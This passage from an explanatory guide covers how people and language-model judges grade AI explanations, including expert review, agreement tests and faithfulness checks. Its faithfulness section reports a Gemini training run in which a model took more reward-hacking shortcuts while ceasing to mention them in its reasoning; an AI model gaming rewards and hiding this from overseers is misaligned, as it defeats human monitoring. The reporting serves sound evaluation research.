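Experts cost much more than crowd workers, so a team may want experts to review only the explanations on which other raters disagree. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, they will be unanimous on about 520 of 1,000 explanations and split on the other 480. The majority will be wrong on about 104 explanations, 96 of them splits.

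If an expert who is right 95% of the time decides all 480 explanations on which the raters split, about 32 wrong grades remain. The expert gives 24 of these, and the other eight are among the explanations on which the raters agreed unanimously. If the expert instead grades 480 explanations chosen at random, about 78 wrong grades remain.

This plan fails if the raters tend to make the same mistakes, because those mistakes look like agreement. In the intermediate case from the discussion of voting, all three raters misjudge the same 100 explanations, and none of these would reach the expert. The remedy is to also send the expert some explanations on which the raters agreed. In that example, a random sample of 50 of these would contain about seven mistakes, enough to show that something was wrong.

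Disagreement between language models can serve the same purpose before any person has graded anything. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, six models labeled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions by teaching strategy. The researchers measured disagreement with normalized entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a label and n is the number of models. The score is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if all six differ. An even split between two labels scores only 0.39, while an even split among three scores 0.61, so remarks that scatter the models across many labels get priority. A pass/fail grade could score at most 0.39.

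The experts' answers went into the written definitions of the labels, which the models then used to label new remarks. The models matched the experts' agreed labels most often, 64.9% of the time, when experts had labeled the disputed remarks and explained their reasoning. The rate was 60.5% when experts had answered general questions about the definitions, and 57.8% with definitions that two experts had developed over six months of weekly meetings.

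A few hours of expert time therefore improved the models' results more than months of ordinary revision. But the experts already knew the task, so newcomers might need longer. The test measured how well models follow the definitions, and did not measure whether people would find the definitions clearer. Even in the best case, the models' answers were wrong about a third of the time, and better definitions don't determine what grade a particular explanation should get.

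### Keeping the disagreement

A team can also leave the grades as they are. The simplest way is to publish every grade, or the share of raters who chose each grade. A reader learns more from "Two of three raters would accept this explanation" than from an average of 3.3. Another option is to model each rater separately and predict, for example, how the arithmetic teacher would grade a new explanation.

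The argument for doing so is that many differences between people are stable and carry information. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) looked for stable differences in the labels and explanations that four people wrote for VariErr NLI. These four people were explaining their own decisions, not grading a model's explanations. Given one label and its explanation, a classifier identified which of the four had written them 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given fifty such pairs from the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time.

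This shows that people differ from each other in consistent ways, but those differences may not always be worth keeping. Some were differences in writing style, such as how long the explanations were and how often they used words like "might". The four people also differed in how often they chose each label, which is closer to a difference of judgment. But a rater can also be consistently careless, and a model of that rater would reproduce the carelessness.

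A team can keep every rater's grade and still choose a rule for turning the grades into a decision. This answers the main objection to keeping them all, which is that a developer has to release a model or hold it back, and needs a score for each model to compare two. The table assumes three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time, whether an explanation is sound or flawed.

| Reject an explanation if | Flawed explanations rejected | Sound explanations rejected |
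|---|---|---|
| Any rater calls it flawed | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| At least two do | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| All three do | 51.2% | 0.8% |

Rejecting half of the sound explanations may be acceptable for advice about drug doses if it catches nearly all the dangerous ones, but it would make no sense for explanations of film recommendations. If the team had stored only the majority's verdict, it couldn't change the rule later when it needed the same explanations for a riskier purpose.

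No rule for combining grades is neutral when raters hold different standards. If one psychiatrist thinks every reply must remind users they are talking to an AI, and two don't, a majority vote adopts the two psychiatrists' policy, and an average of the three grades follows neither policy. The developer may have good reasons to prefer the stricter policy, such as a legal duty or evidence about its users. If so, it should write that requirement into the rubric and say who chose it.

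## Language models as additional raters

Human grades are expensive, so many teams also have a language model grade explanations. The model can serve as one more rater on a panel, sort explanations before people read them, or take over the grading once it has done well enough on human-graded items. Evidence for one of these uses may not apply to another. For example, a model that helps two people break a tie may still be a poor choice for grading 1,000 explanations alone. Results also depend on the model, and several of the best-known studies tested models from 2023 and 2024 that are now far behind the best ones.

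### Adding a model to a panel

Five crowd workers graded every item in ACORN, so it can be used to test what a model adds to a panel that grades explanations. Brassard and colleagues compared the grades of smaller groups of workers with the full panel's majority grade, both with and without a 2024 model, such as GPT-4o, added to each group.

Models helped only the smallest groups. Adding a model to two workers raised the correlation by 0.019, to 0.83, whereas three workers without a model reached 0.89. A group of three did slightly worse with a model, and a group of four gained only 0.004.

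The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because the third worker's grades counted toward the full panel's majority and the model's didn't. But a team with three or more human raters has little reason to expect that adding a model of that generation would improve its majority grades.

### Swapping a person for a model

In a second test, Brassard and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen human rater out of five with a model and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. If the model grades differently from people, alpha should fall. In the final version of their paper, the larger models kept alpha about the same or raised it on most questions. Alpha averaged over the eight questions was 0.570 with five people, 0.587 with GPT-4o, and 0.580 with either Llama 3.1 405B or Mixtral 8x22B. It fell to 0.547 with the smaller Gemma 2 27B.

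They also measured how well each model's grades correlated with the majority grade of all five people. The table gives both results for GPT-4o.

| Question about the explanation | Alpha, five people | Alpha, four people and GPT-4o | GPT-4o's correlation with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it show the difference between the answers? | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Which answer does it support? | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
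| How good is it overall? | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| How much new information does it give? | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Is it factual? | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Is it well written? | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Does it contain anything unnecessary? | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o's average correlation was about 0.72. Brassard and colleagues conclude that models behave much like individual raters but can't replace a whole panel.

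Replacing one of five human raters with a model is an easy test for the model to pass, because only four of the ten pairs of raters include it. Even a model that graded at random would lower alpha only from 0.57 to about 0.34, so one slightly worse than a person would barely change it. A model can also raise alpha by usually choosing the most common answer, since it will then agree with individual raters more often than they agree with one another. Such a model is useful if the team wants the majority view, but it hides differences of judgment.

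The correlations are hard to judge because there is no human benchmark to compare them with. A sixth crowd worker wouldn't match the majority perfectly either, so a correlation of 0.69 on factual correctness may be better than it sounds.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide that benchmark by comparing the model with a person who has been left out of the panel. The test works as follows:

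1. At least three people and the model grade a random sample of items.
2. The team leaves out one person. For each item, it measures how closely that person's grade matches the remaining people's grades, and how closely the model's grade does. For categories, the measure is the share of the remaining people who chose the same grade. For numerical grades, it is the typical distance from their grades.
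3. The team finds the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both.
4. It subtracts a cost margin from the person's share, because human grades cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. The model wins against that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share.
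6. The team repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Three raters gave the explanation of 36 + 59 completeness grades of 5, 2 and 3, and the model might give it a 3. If the team leaves out the rater who gave a 5, the model's grade is closer than that rater's to the remaining grades, 2 and 3. If it leaves out the arithmetic teacher, who gave a 2, the model's grade is again closer to the remaining grades, 5 and 3. The model ties with the third rater, who also gave a 3. The teacher therefore scores worse than the model on this item, even if a complete explanation does need place value.

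Calderon and colleagues prove that the model that would score best on their test always returns the panel's majority grade, or the panel's mean when grades are numerical. A model that lowered its grade because of an error the whole panel had missed would therefore score worse.

The cost margin can decide the result. Suppose an expert and a model grade 100 items. They tie on 65, the expert is closer to the other raters on 20, and the model is closer on 15. The expert therefore does at least as well as the model on 85% of the items, and the model does at least as well as the expert on 80%. With the 20-point margin for experts, the model has to beat 65%, and its 80% is significantly higher (p < 0.01). With the 10-point margin for crowd workers, it has to beat 75%, and its 80% is not significantly higher (p = 0.20). The test is therefore most lenient with models that replace experts, often in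 fields where mistakes matter most. A team that grades medical explanations could reasonably choose a smaller margin.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets of other material, such as summaries, restaurant reviews and photographs of skin lesions. At least one model passed on nine of the ten with some form of prompt. None passed on the tenth, which involved comparing two chatbot conversations. Adding four worked examples to the prompt usually improved the results, while asking the model to reason step by step often made them worse.

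A model could pass on the overall grade but fail on parts of the rubric. In one dataset, four experts graded the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o won against three of them overall. But when the researchers looked at ten aspects separately, every model passed on sensitivity and every model failed on four others, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

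The test doesn't need much data. At a margin of 0.2, the best model usually passed with fewer than 100 items, and in half of the datasets with fewer than 50. At a margin of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150. However, each person must grade enough items for a separate comparison, which is a problem on platforms that spread the work over hundreds of people.

### Results for newer models

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement with a stricter version of ACORN's swap. It draws three human grades for each item, replaces one with the model's grade, and compares alpha before and after. It repeats this on hundreds of resampled sets of items to account for chance. The test allows the swap to increase disagreement by up to 10%, so if the human panel's alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.56. The model passes if a larger drop is unlikely given the resampled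 results.

They tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With each model's best prompt they passed in 95 (47%), although trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

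Whether models passed depended heavily on the task. All eleven models that could take part passed at labeling opinions in restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people had an alpha of 0.90 and adding even the best model lowered it to 0.61. Better models therefore still need to be tested on each task, and passing on restaurant reviews is not a reason to trust a model to grade explanations.

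One dataset of photographs came with known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picks out accurate models. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, as they were here (94% accurate on average).

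### Disagreements with professionals

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of AI answers to 25 requests in each field. The answers gave advice rather than explanations of a model's output. An LLM judge of that period agreed with the dietitians on 68% of comparisons and with the psychologists on 64%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

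When a model and a dietitian agree in 68% of cases, the dietitian may have been wrong in some of the other 32%. If each picks the better answer 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Whether 64% agreement with psychologists is low also depends on how often two psychologists agree with each other.

In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), nine language models consistently gave AI answers higher grades than mental health professionals did, and overlooked safety problems that the professionals had noticed. The answers were again advice. GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and human therapists had each answered 100 questions from real patients. One hundred professionals gave 2,000 evaluations, five per answer, and the nine models graded the same answers with the same rubric. GPT-4o was also too generous in the Chinese study of crisis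 dialogues.

Generous grading is easier to fix than a missing warning, which no correction can recover. If a judge adds half a point to every grade, the ranking stays the same and the team can subtract the half point.

An overall grade can hide specific problems, even when professionals give it. Llama 3.3's answers had the highest average overall grade of the three models, 4.29 out of 5. But in 14% of its evaluations, professionals said the answer contained medical advice that only a licensed professional should give, compared with 7% for GPT-4 and 8% for Gemini. A team that asked its judge only for an overall grade would miss this.

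Language models did better as raters in a study of empathy. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts, a group of crowd workers and three models grade 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions from four rubrics. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowd workers were less reliable than the experts or Gemini.

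These two figures aren't quite comparable. The 0.58 is the agreement between one expert and another, while the 0.60 is the agreement between the model and the median grade of all three experts, which contains less random error. Given the 0.58 between experts, a fourth expert of the same quality should reach about 0.66 against that median. By this rough calculation, the model was a little less reliable than another expert would have been, although it cost far less.

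The model agreed with experts mainly on the questions where experts agreed with one another. Experts had a kappa of 0.77 on whether a reply offered practical advice, which anyone can see in the text, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. This study's results may also be more positive than Li and colleagues' because it asked about visible features, whereas recognizing unsafe advice takes knowledge that isn't in the text. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the models.

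### Descriptions of a model's internal parts

Two checks from 2026 used newer models to grade explanations of how a language model works inside. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) studied models that send each piece of text to only a few of their many sub-networks. One language model described the kind of text each sub-network receives, and another, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided whether passages fitted the descriptions. Two people also judged 150 passages. They agreed with each other on 81% (a kappa of 0.49) and with GPT-5.6 Luna on 86% (a kappa of 0.60).

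The language model seems to have been about as consistent as a person, though the sample is too small to show that it was more consistent. The raters matched passages to a description instead of grading the description itself. The advantage over ordinary grading is that the researchers know which passages the sub-network received, so they can test the description against the sub-network's behavior instead of asking whether it sounds right.

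*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to grade the prose directly. AI agents wrote descriptions of circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that together carry out a task. The circuits came from known programs, so each component had a correct description to compare with. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every description as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and the researchers kept the lower grade. Some of the agents ran on these same two models, so keeping the lower grade limited favoritism.

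Two people graded 68 descriptions of 17 components without knowing which agent had written each one. Kappa was 0.83 between the two people and 0.76 between their lower grades and the judges' lower grades. For descriptions of what a whole circuit does, the two kappas were 0.96 and 0.80.

This is the strongest of these results for grading explanations, but the conditions were favorable because the raters, like the German physicians with their flashcards, had a reference answer. There is usually no reference answer for why a chatbot recommended a treatment. The 68 descriptions also cover only 17 components, four for each, so the effective sample is smaller than 68.

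### Matching people who disagree

A model can match human agreement even when the human grades contain no information. If three raters and a model all toss coins to pass or fail 100 explanations, then in the Alternative Annotator Test the model will tie with the left-out rater on about 75 explanations and do better on about half of the rest. Because the model and the rater do better about equally often, the model will almost always pass with a margin of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues expect high disagreement to make passing harder because it makes the comparison noisier, but here the margin outweighs the noise.

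Omar and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated their own test. A model that graded at random could pass only when human alpha was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The five pathologists who graded explanations of diagnoses had a single-rater reliability of 0.138 at best. This is a different measure from alpha, but it suggests that their grades would be a poor basis for approving a model.

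People may also disagree because several grades are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that teams usually reduce the human grades for each item to one "gold" label, even when the criteria can validly be interpreted in more than one way. If the rubric doesn't say whether a complete explanation must justify carrying, both a 5 and a 3 are defensible for the addition explanation. A model that gives a 5 then counts as wrong if most raters gave a 3. One remedy is to ask raters to mark every grade they would accept, and to count the model as wrong only when it gives a grade that none of them accepts.

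High agreement between a model and human raters does not guarantee that their grades are right, because both can make the same mistake. If both overrate fluent writing, their grades will match but be too high. An LLM judge that sees only the explanation also can't judge its faithfulness any better than a person can.

Some questions are about the rater's own reaction. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model rate statements such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process." The explanations showed how a program had classified iris flowers and weren't ordinary prose. They conclude that models can assess explanations on such ratings but aren't ready to replace people. On this kind of question, a model can at best predict what readers would feel, so the team still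 needs some readers to check its answers against.

### Sorting explanations before people grade them

Brassard and colleagues recommend using models heavily during development and filtering, and leaving the final evaluation to people. This approach suits faults that models detect well, such as an explanation that supports a different answer from the one given. It is riskier if a model judge decides which explanations a safety expert will see.

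Suppose 50 of 1,000 medical explanations are dangerous. The judge flags 200 explanations, including 30 of the dangerous ones, and experts read only those 200. Even if the experts make no mistakes, 20 dangerous explanations remain among the 800 unread ones. If the experts also read a random 100 of the 800, they have about a 93% chance of finding at least one, which would show the team that the judge misses dangerous explanations, but finding all 20 would take much more reading.

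Bavaresco (2025) warns that companies can retrain or retire closed models at any time, which makes later comparisons invalid or impossible. A team that tests a model as a rater should therefore record the exact version and repeat the test when that version changes. The test should use explanations that aren't in any public dataset, since the model may have been trained on public ones and their grades. The human raters must also grade these explanations without AI, because otherwise the test may only compare one model with another.

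## Whether high grades predict anything else

Agreement between raters, or between raters and a language model, shows only that their opinions match. Researchers can also compare grades with an outcome that raters don't decide, such as whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. Many studies measure this kind of outcome without collecting grades, so they show how useful the explanations are but not whether raters can identify the useful ones.

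### Usefulness to another model

In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (2022), Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to explain why a possible answer to a commonsense question was right or wrong. One version only wrote explanations, while the other also predicted whether the answer was right. They then gave the question, the possible answer and the explanation to BERT, another small model, which made the same prediction. If human grades reflect usefulness, BERT should do better with the explanations people prefer.

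Three of the researchers answered yes/no questions about the explanations for 200 random samples from ECQA. The table shows how often they said yes, and how often BERT chose the right answer after training on explanations from the same source.

| | GPT-2, explains only | GPT-2, also judges | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | 28.5% | 10.7% | 49.0% |
| Factually correct | 44.3% | 33.3% | 59.3% |
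| Adds new information | 12.6% | 21.1% | 17.3% |
| BERT's accuracy | 46.0% | 46.8% | 94.5% |

BERT did no better with the GPT-2 explanations that raters preferred than with the others. Kunz and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the worse explanations contained accidental hints. One question was how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts known to be fake, and "painful memories" was a wrong answer. The version of GPT-2 that only explains wrote "Painful memories is not a feeling", which is sensible but adds nothing. The other version wrote that a person "in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person", which is nonsense, but the word "embarrassed" may have pointed BERT toward a better answer.

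The paper's title claims more than this comparison can support. The comparison uses averages for two explanation writers, and the researchers didn't check whether BERT did better on the individual explanations that raters approved. On their other dataset, e-SNLI, the two writers had similar ratings and similar accuracy, so it can't show whether higher ratings predict higher accuracy. The human-written explanations did best on both validity and accuracy, but some of them state that an option is incorrect, which gives BERT the answer.

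Explanations often give away the answer. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, crowd workers judged that 85.8% of ECQA's explanations and 30.0% of CoS-E's supplied useful background knowledge. But when workers saw only an explanation and the possible answers, without the question, they picked the right answer for 78% of ECQA's explanations and 43% of CoS-E's. For example, one explanation says that Mexico produces a lot of coffee. The other options are places such as a diner and a kitchen, so a reader can guess "Mexico" without seeing the question.

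The same researchers trained T5, another older model, with 5% of CoS-E's explanations. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 89.0% with explanations that leaked the answer without adding knowledge. It rose from 40.7% to 59.9% with those that added knowledge without leaking the answer, which the paper reports as a 47% improvement. That figure covers only 59 questions, and its baseline is a model that had never trained on explanations and was less accurate when given them. Without explanations, that model got 57.0% of all questions right, so the added knowledge may have helped very little.

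Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, judge the quality of human-written explanations by how much they help or harm a model, both when it learns from them and when it reads them while answering. This avoids relying on raters' opinions, but the score depends on the model, because a fact that helps a weak model doesn't help one that already knows it. The experiments used models that are now far out of date, and current models probably need little help with the kinds of questions tested.

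### Predicting the next answer

A reader who understands why a model gave an answer should be able to predict how it will answer similar questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a test:

1. GPT-4 answers a question and explains the answer. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, it said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork isn't common and a BLT contains bacon.
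2. A language model writes related questions, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
3. People read the original question, answer and explanation, and infer what GPT-4 will say to each new question. They can also say that the explanation doesn't settle it. Here they would expect another yes.
4. The researchers put the new question to GPT-4. It said no, so the explanation had misled its readers.

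An explanation's precision is how often readers correctly predict the model's answers to new questions, counting only the questions where they could make a prediction. GPT-4's explanations averaged between 81% and 84% on yes/no questions, where guessing would give 50%. The BLT explanation would probably get high grades for plausibility, because it is coherent and its facts are reasonable, but it was misleading about how GPT-4 would answer the next question.

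Predicting a model's other answers from its explanation also takes judgment. Suppose a model compares average lifespans to explain why a monkey wouldn't outlive a human. Some people think this explanation shows how the model would decide whether turtles outlive sharks, while others object that it mentions neither animal. Even workers who had passed an 11-question exam agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of about 0.50.

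Chen and colleagues then compared precision with people's plausibility grades, using four explanations of each question, and found an average correlation of 0.012. Different raters' plausibility grades had a correlation of 0.388, so the raters agreed to some extent, but what they agreed on had almost nothing to do with how the model would behave. Chen and colleagues warn that training models to win human approval may therefore not make their explanations more informative.

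The true correlation could be somewhat higher, because the test was noisy enough that it could easily miss a modest relationship. Each explanation had about six usable follow-up questions, so if its true precision were 80%, its measured precision would have a standard error of about 16 points. The four ways of producing explanations differed by only about seven points on average.

#### Comparing predictions with and without the explanation

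Readers can often predict a model's next answer from its first answer alone. Chen and colleagues didn't measure this, so their precision scores can't show how much the explanation added. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people make predictions without and with the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-phase design.

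In Hong and Roth's study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on yes/no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The accuracy gain was roughly 15 extra correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. Because confidence rose far more than accuracy, readers asked whether an explanation helped them understand the model would probably greatly overstate its benefit.

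The volunteers' comments show how an explanation can help or mislead. One person used a remark about the National School Lunch Program to correctly predict GPT-4's answer about school lunches. Another read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. That prediction was wrong, although the person had predicted correctly before reading the explanation.

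Explanations helped language models much more than they helped people, raising a weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Part of this gain may have come from the models guessing more often, since they could decline to predict. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so models were a poor substitute for human readers in this test.

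This matters for the largest recent study, in which every predictor was a language model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, for example, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease, and the predictors then had to say how it would decide about a slightly different patient. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that explanations deliver:

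gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. But depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the gain came from reading a good argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it. The study didn't collect human grades, so it can't show whether raters would have preferred the explanations that helped most.

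Prediction is harder to test when the output is a summary or a story, because a reader can't list every text the model might write. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) proposes checking for individual pieces of information instead, such as whether the next summary includes the facts that an explanation led readers to expect.

Some readers use explanations only to get the right answer, not to predict how the model will behave. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) tested whether explanations help lay people answer questions and found the benefit far from satisfactory. An explanation's similarity to a human-written one was a poor guide to its usefulness, and whether it helped with similar, unseen questions was a better one. This is a good reason to measure what readers do after reading an explanation as well as what they think of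 it.

### Evidence of faithfulness

Raters can't judge faithfulness from the text alone, because a model that carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 and a model that didn't could explain the sum in the same words. Any difference between the grades for the two explanations would be due to chance.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained models to make their explanations more consistent with what drove their answers. Three graduate students graded the explanations' plausibility from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.92 before this training and 2.88 after it. The paper uses these grades only to check that the explanations still read well, because faithfulness depends on signals inside the model that raters can't see.

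Testers can get some of the missing evidence by altering the model's input. If a model says it based a diagnosis on the patient's age, a tester can change only the age and ask again. The tester should run both versions several times, because models can answer the same question differently. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, so the test also needs a harmless edit for comparison. If changing the age alters eight answers out of ten and removing a comma alters one, the claim about age has good support. If changing the age alters nothing, the claim is doubtful, although the patient's symptoms may have been enough for the diagnosis on their own.

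A tester should also change things the explanation doesn't mention. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A rater who saw only the first explanation might reasonably have given it full marks.

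Training can even remove evidence from the text. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

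*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The penalized run was small and not part of any production model.

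The incident shows what human raters could miss, although it didn't involve any. Someone who read only the reasoning would have found fewer signs of cheating at the end of training, even though the solutions contained more of them than before. Raters would need to see the solutions too, and know which features indicate a shortcut. Rewarding a model for highly graded explanations could create a similar pressure, because the model can raise its grades by leaving out whatever raters dislike.

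### When a sound argument is enough

Faithfulness doesn't matter for every use. Mathematicians accept a proof if each step follows from the last, no matter how its author found it. The explanation of 36 + 59 is useful to a child learning to add, even though Claude used another method. Herrewijnen and colleagues extend this view to decisions and suggest treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor.

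This and their other claim, that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, can both be right, depending on what the reader is relying on. A doctor who can check each piece of evidence against the patient's record doesn't need to know how the model found it. But suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's address and gives low income as the reason. The applicant might spend a year earning more and be refused again. An auditor looking for discrimination would also be misled, even if low income would have been a sound reason to refuse.

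When an explanation only needs to be a sound argument, raters should grade whether it is sound and whether it omits important evidence on the other side, not how plausible it seems. An argument can be convincing because it leaves out the evidence against it, and convincing text made laypeople worse at judging skin conditions when the AI was wrong.

### Checking validity within a project

A team can test its own raters by including explanations whose quality it already knows. Chen and colleagues made GPT models justify answers the models hadn't chosen, on questions the models had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so their prediction test could detect bad explanations. The 2022 study of free-form rationales used empty explanations that only restated the question and its answer. Crowd workers preferred ECQA's explanation to the empty one in 73 of 100 pairs, but chose the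 empty one in nine.

For a project with 1,000 explanations, a practical procedure would be:

1. **Choose the outcome first.** The team writes down what a high grade should predict, such as a true explanation or a reader who can solve the next problem.
2. **Prepare known-good items.** Experts check 50 explanations against reliable sources and correct any faults.
3. **Plant errors.** The team makes a copy of each and adds one error, such as a wrong number, a conclusion that doesn't follow, or a missing warning. The style and length should stay about the same, so that raters can't spot the copies without reading them properly.
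4. **Mix them in.** Raters grade these items along with the others, without knowing which they are. No rater sees both versions of the same explanation.
5. **Count both kinds of mistake.** The team records how many planted errors the raters catch and how many good explanations they wrongly mark as flawed, with separate counts for each type of error.

Suppose the raters catch 40 of the 50 planted errors and wrongly flag five of the 50 good explanations. Their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, and their false-alarm rate is 10%. If they flag 190 of the 1,000 real explanations, the team can estimate the number of flawed ones, f:

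0.8f + 0.1(1,000 − f) = 190

This gives f ≈ 129. About 103 of the 190 flags would be correct and 87 would be false alarms, and another 26 flawed explanations would have passed. None of these numbers can be calculated from the agreement score.

The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, but real ones may well be harder. A number that someone has changed often clashes with the rest of the text, whereas a model that starts from a false belief may write a whole explanation consistent with that belief. The team should add real errors from earlier projects when it has them. To test whether grades reflect faithfulness, it can have raters grade explanations from tests in which the model followed a hint, including explanations that admit this and explanations that don't. If both groups get the same grades, the grades don't measure that kind of unfaithfulness.

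Testing whether grades predict a later outcome is the hardest check to arrange but the most informative. For explanations of addition, the team could randomly assign children to read explanations with high or low grades, then ask them to solve 47 + 38. It should use many explanations in each group, so that one unusually good or bad text doesn't decide the result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, it would need about 350 children per group.

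The test needs to include low-graded explanations, because a team that shows readers only the high-graded ones can't find out whether the others would have worked just as well. Showing patients a wrong medical explanation could harm them, so doctors could instead read both kinds in a simulated case and choose a treatment. The team could then compare their choices with what is already known about the patient.

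## What surveys and audits show about practice

Most of the studies described so far examine grading itself, so their researchers probably took more care than people on an ordinary project would. Evidence about ordinary projects comes from reviews of published papers, a small set of interviews and a news report. Most of it concerns medical answers and chatbot replies, and only the interviews deal mainly with explanations.

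### Health care studies

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded health-related text written by language models. The search covered work published between January 2016 and July 2025, but the earliest study it found dates from 2023. The raters mostly graded answers and advice rather than explanations of a model's own output, and all but one of the studies tested ChatGPT.

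In the review, 26 clinical studies cover text that supports doctors' decisions, and 45 public health studies cover information for patients and the public. The table shows how many studies in each group graded each property.

| Property | Clinical | Public health |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 62% | 64% |
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 27% | 11% |
| Logical structure | 15% | 2% |
| No internal contradictions | 15% | 4% |
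| Ease of understanding | 27% | 44% |
| Possible harm | 8% | 22% |
| Same answer when asked again | 8% | 13% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that clinical studies give more weight to medical validity and logic, while public health studies give more weight to whether laypeople can understand the text and use it safely. That is plausible, but the groups are small, and none of the differences in the table is statistically significant by Fisher's exact test. More worryingly, only 12 of the 71 studies graded possible harm, and only one checked whether the text gave appropriate warnings.

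Nearly all the studies (68 of 71) stated what kind of people the raters were. In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Of the 68 studies, 47 had panels of five or fewer, including 22 with only one or two raters.

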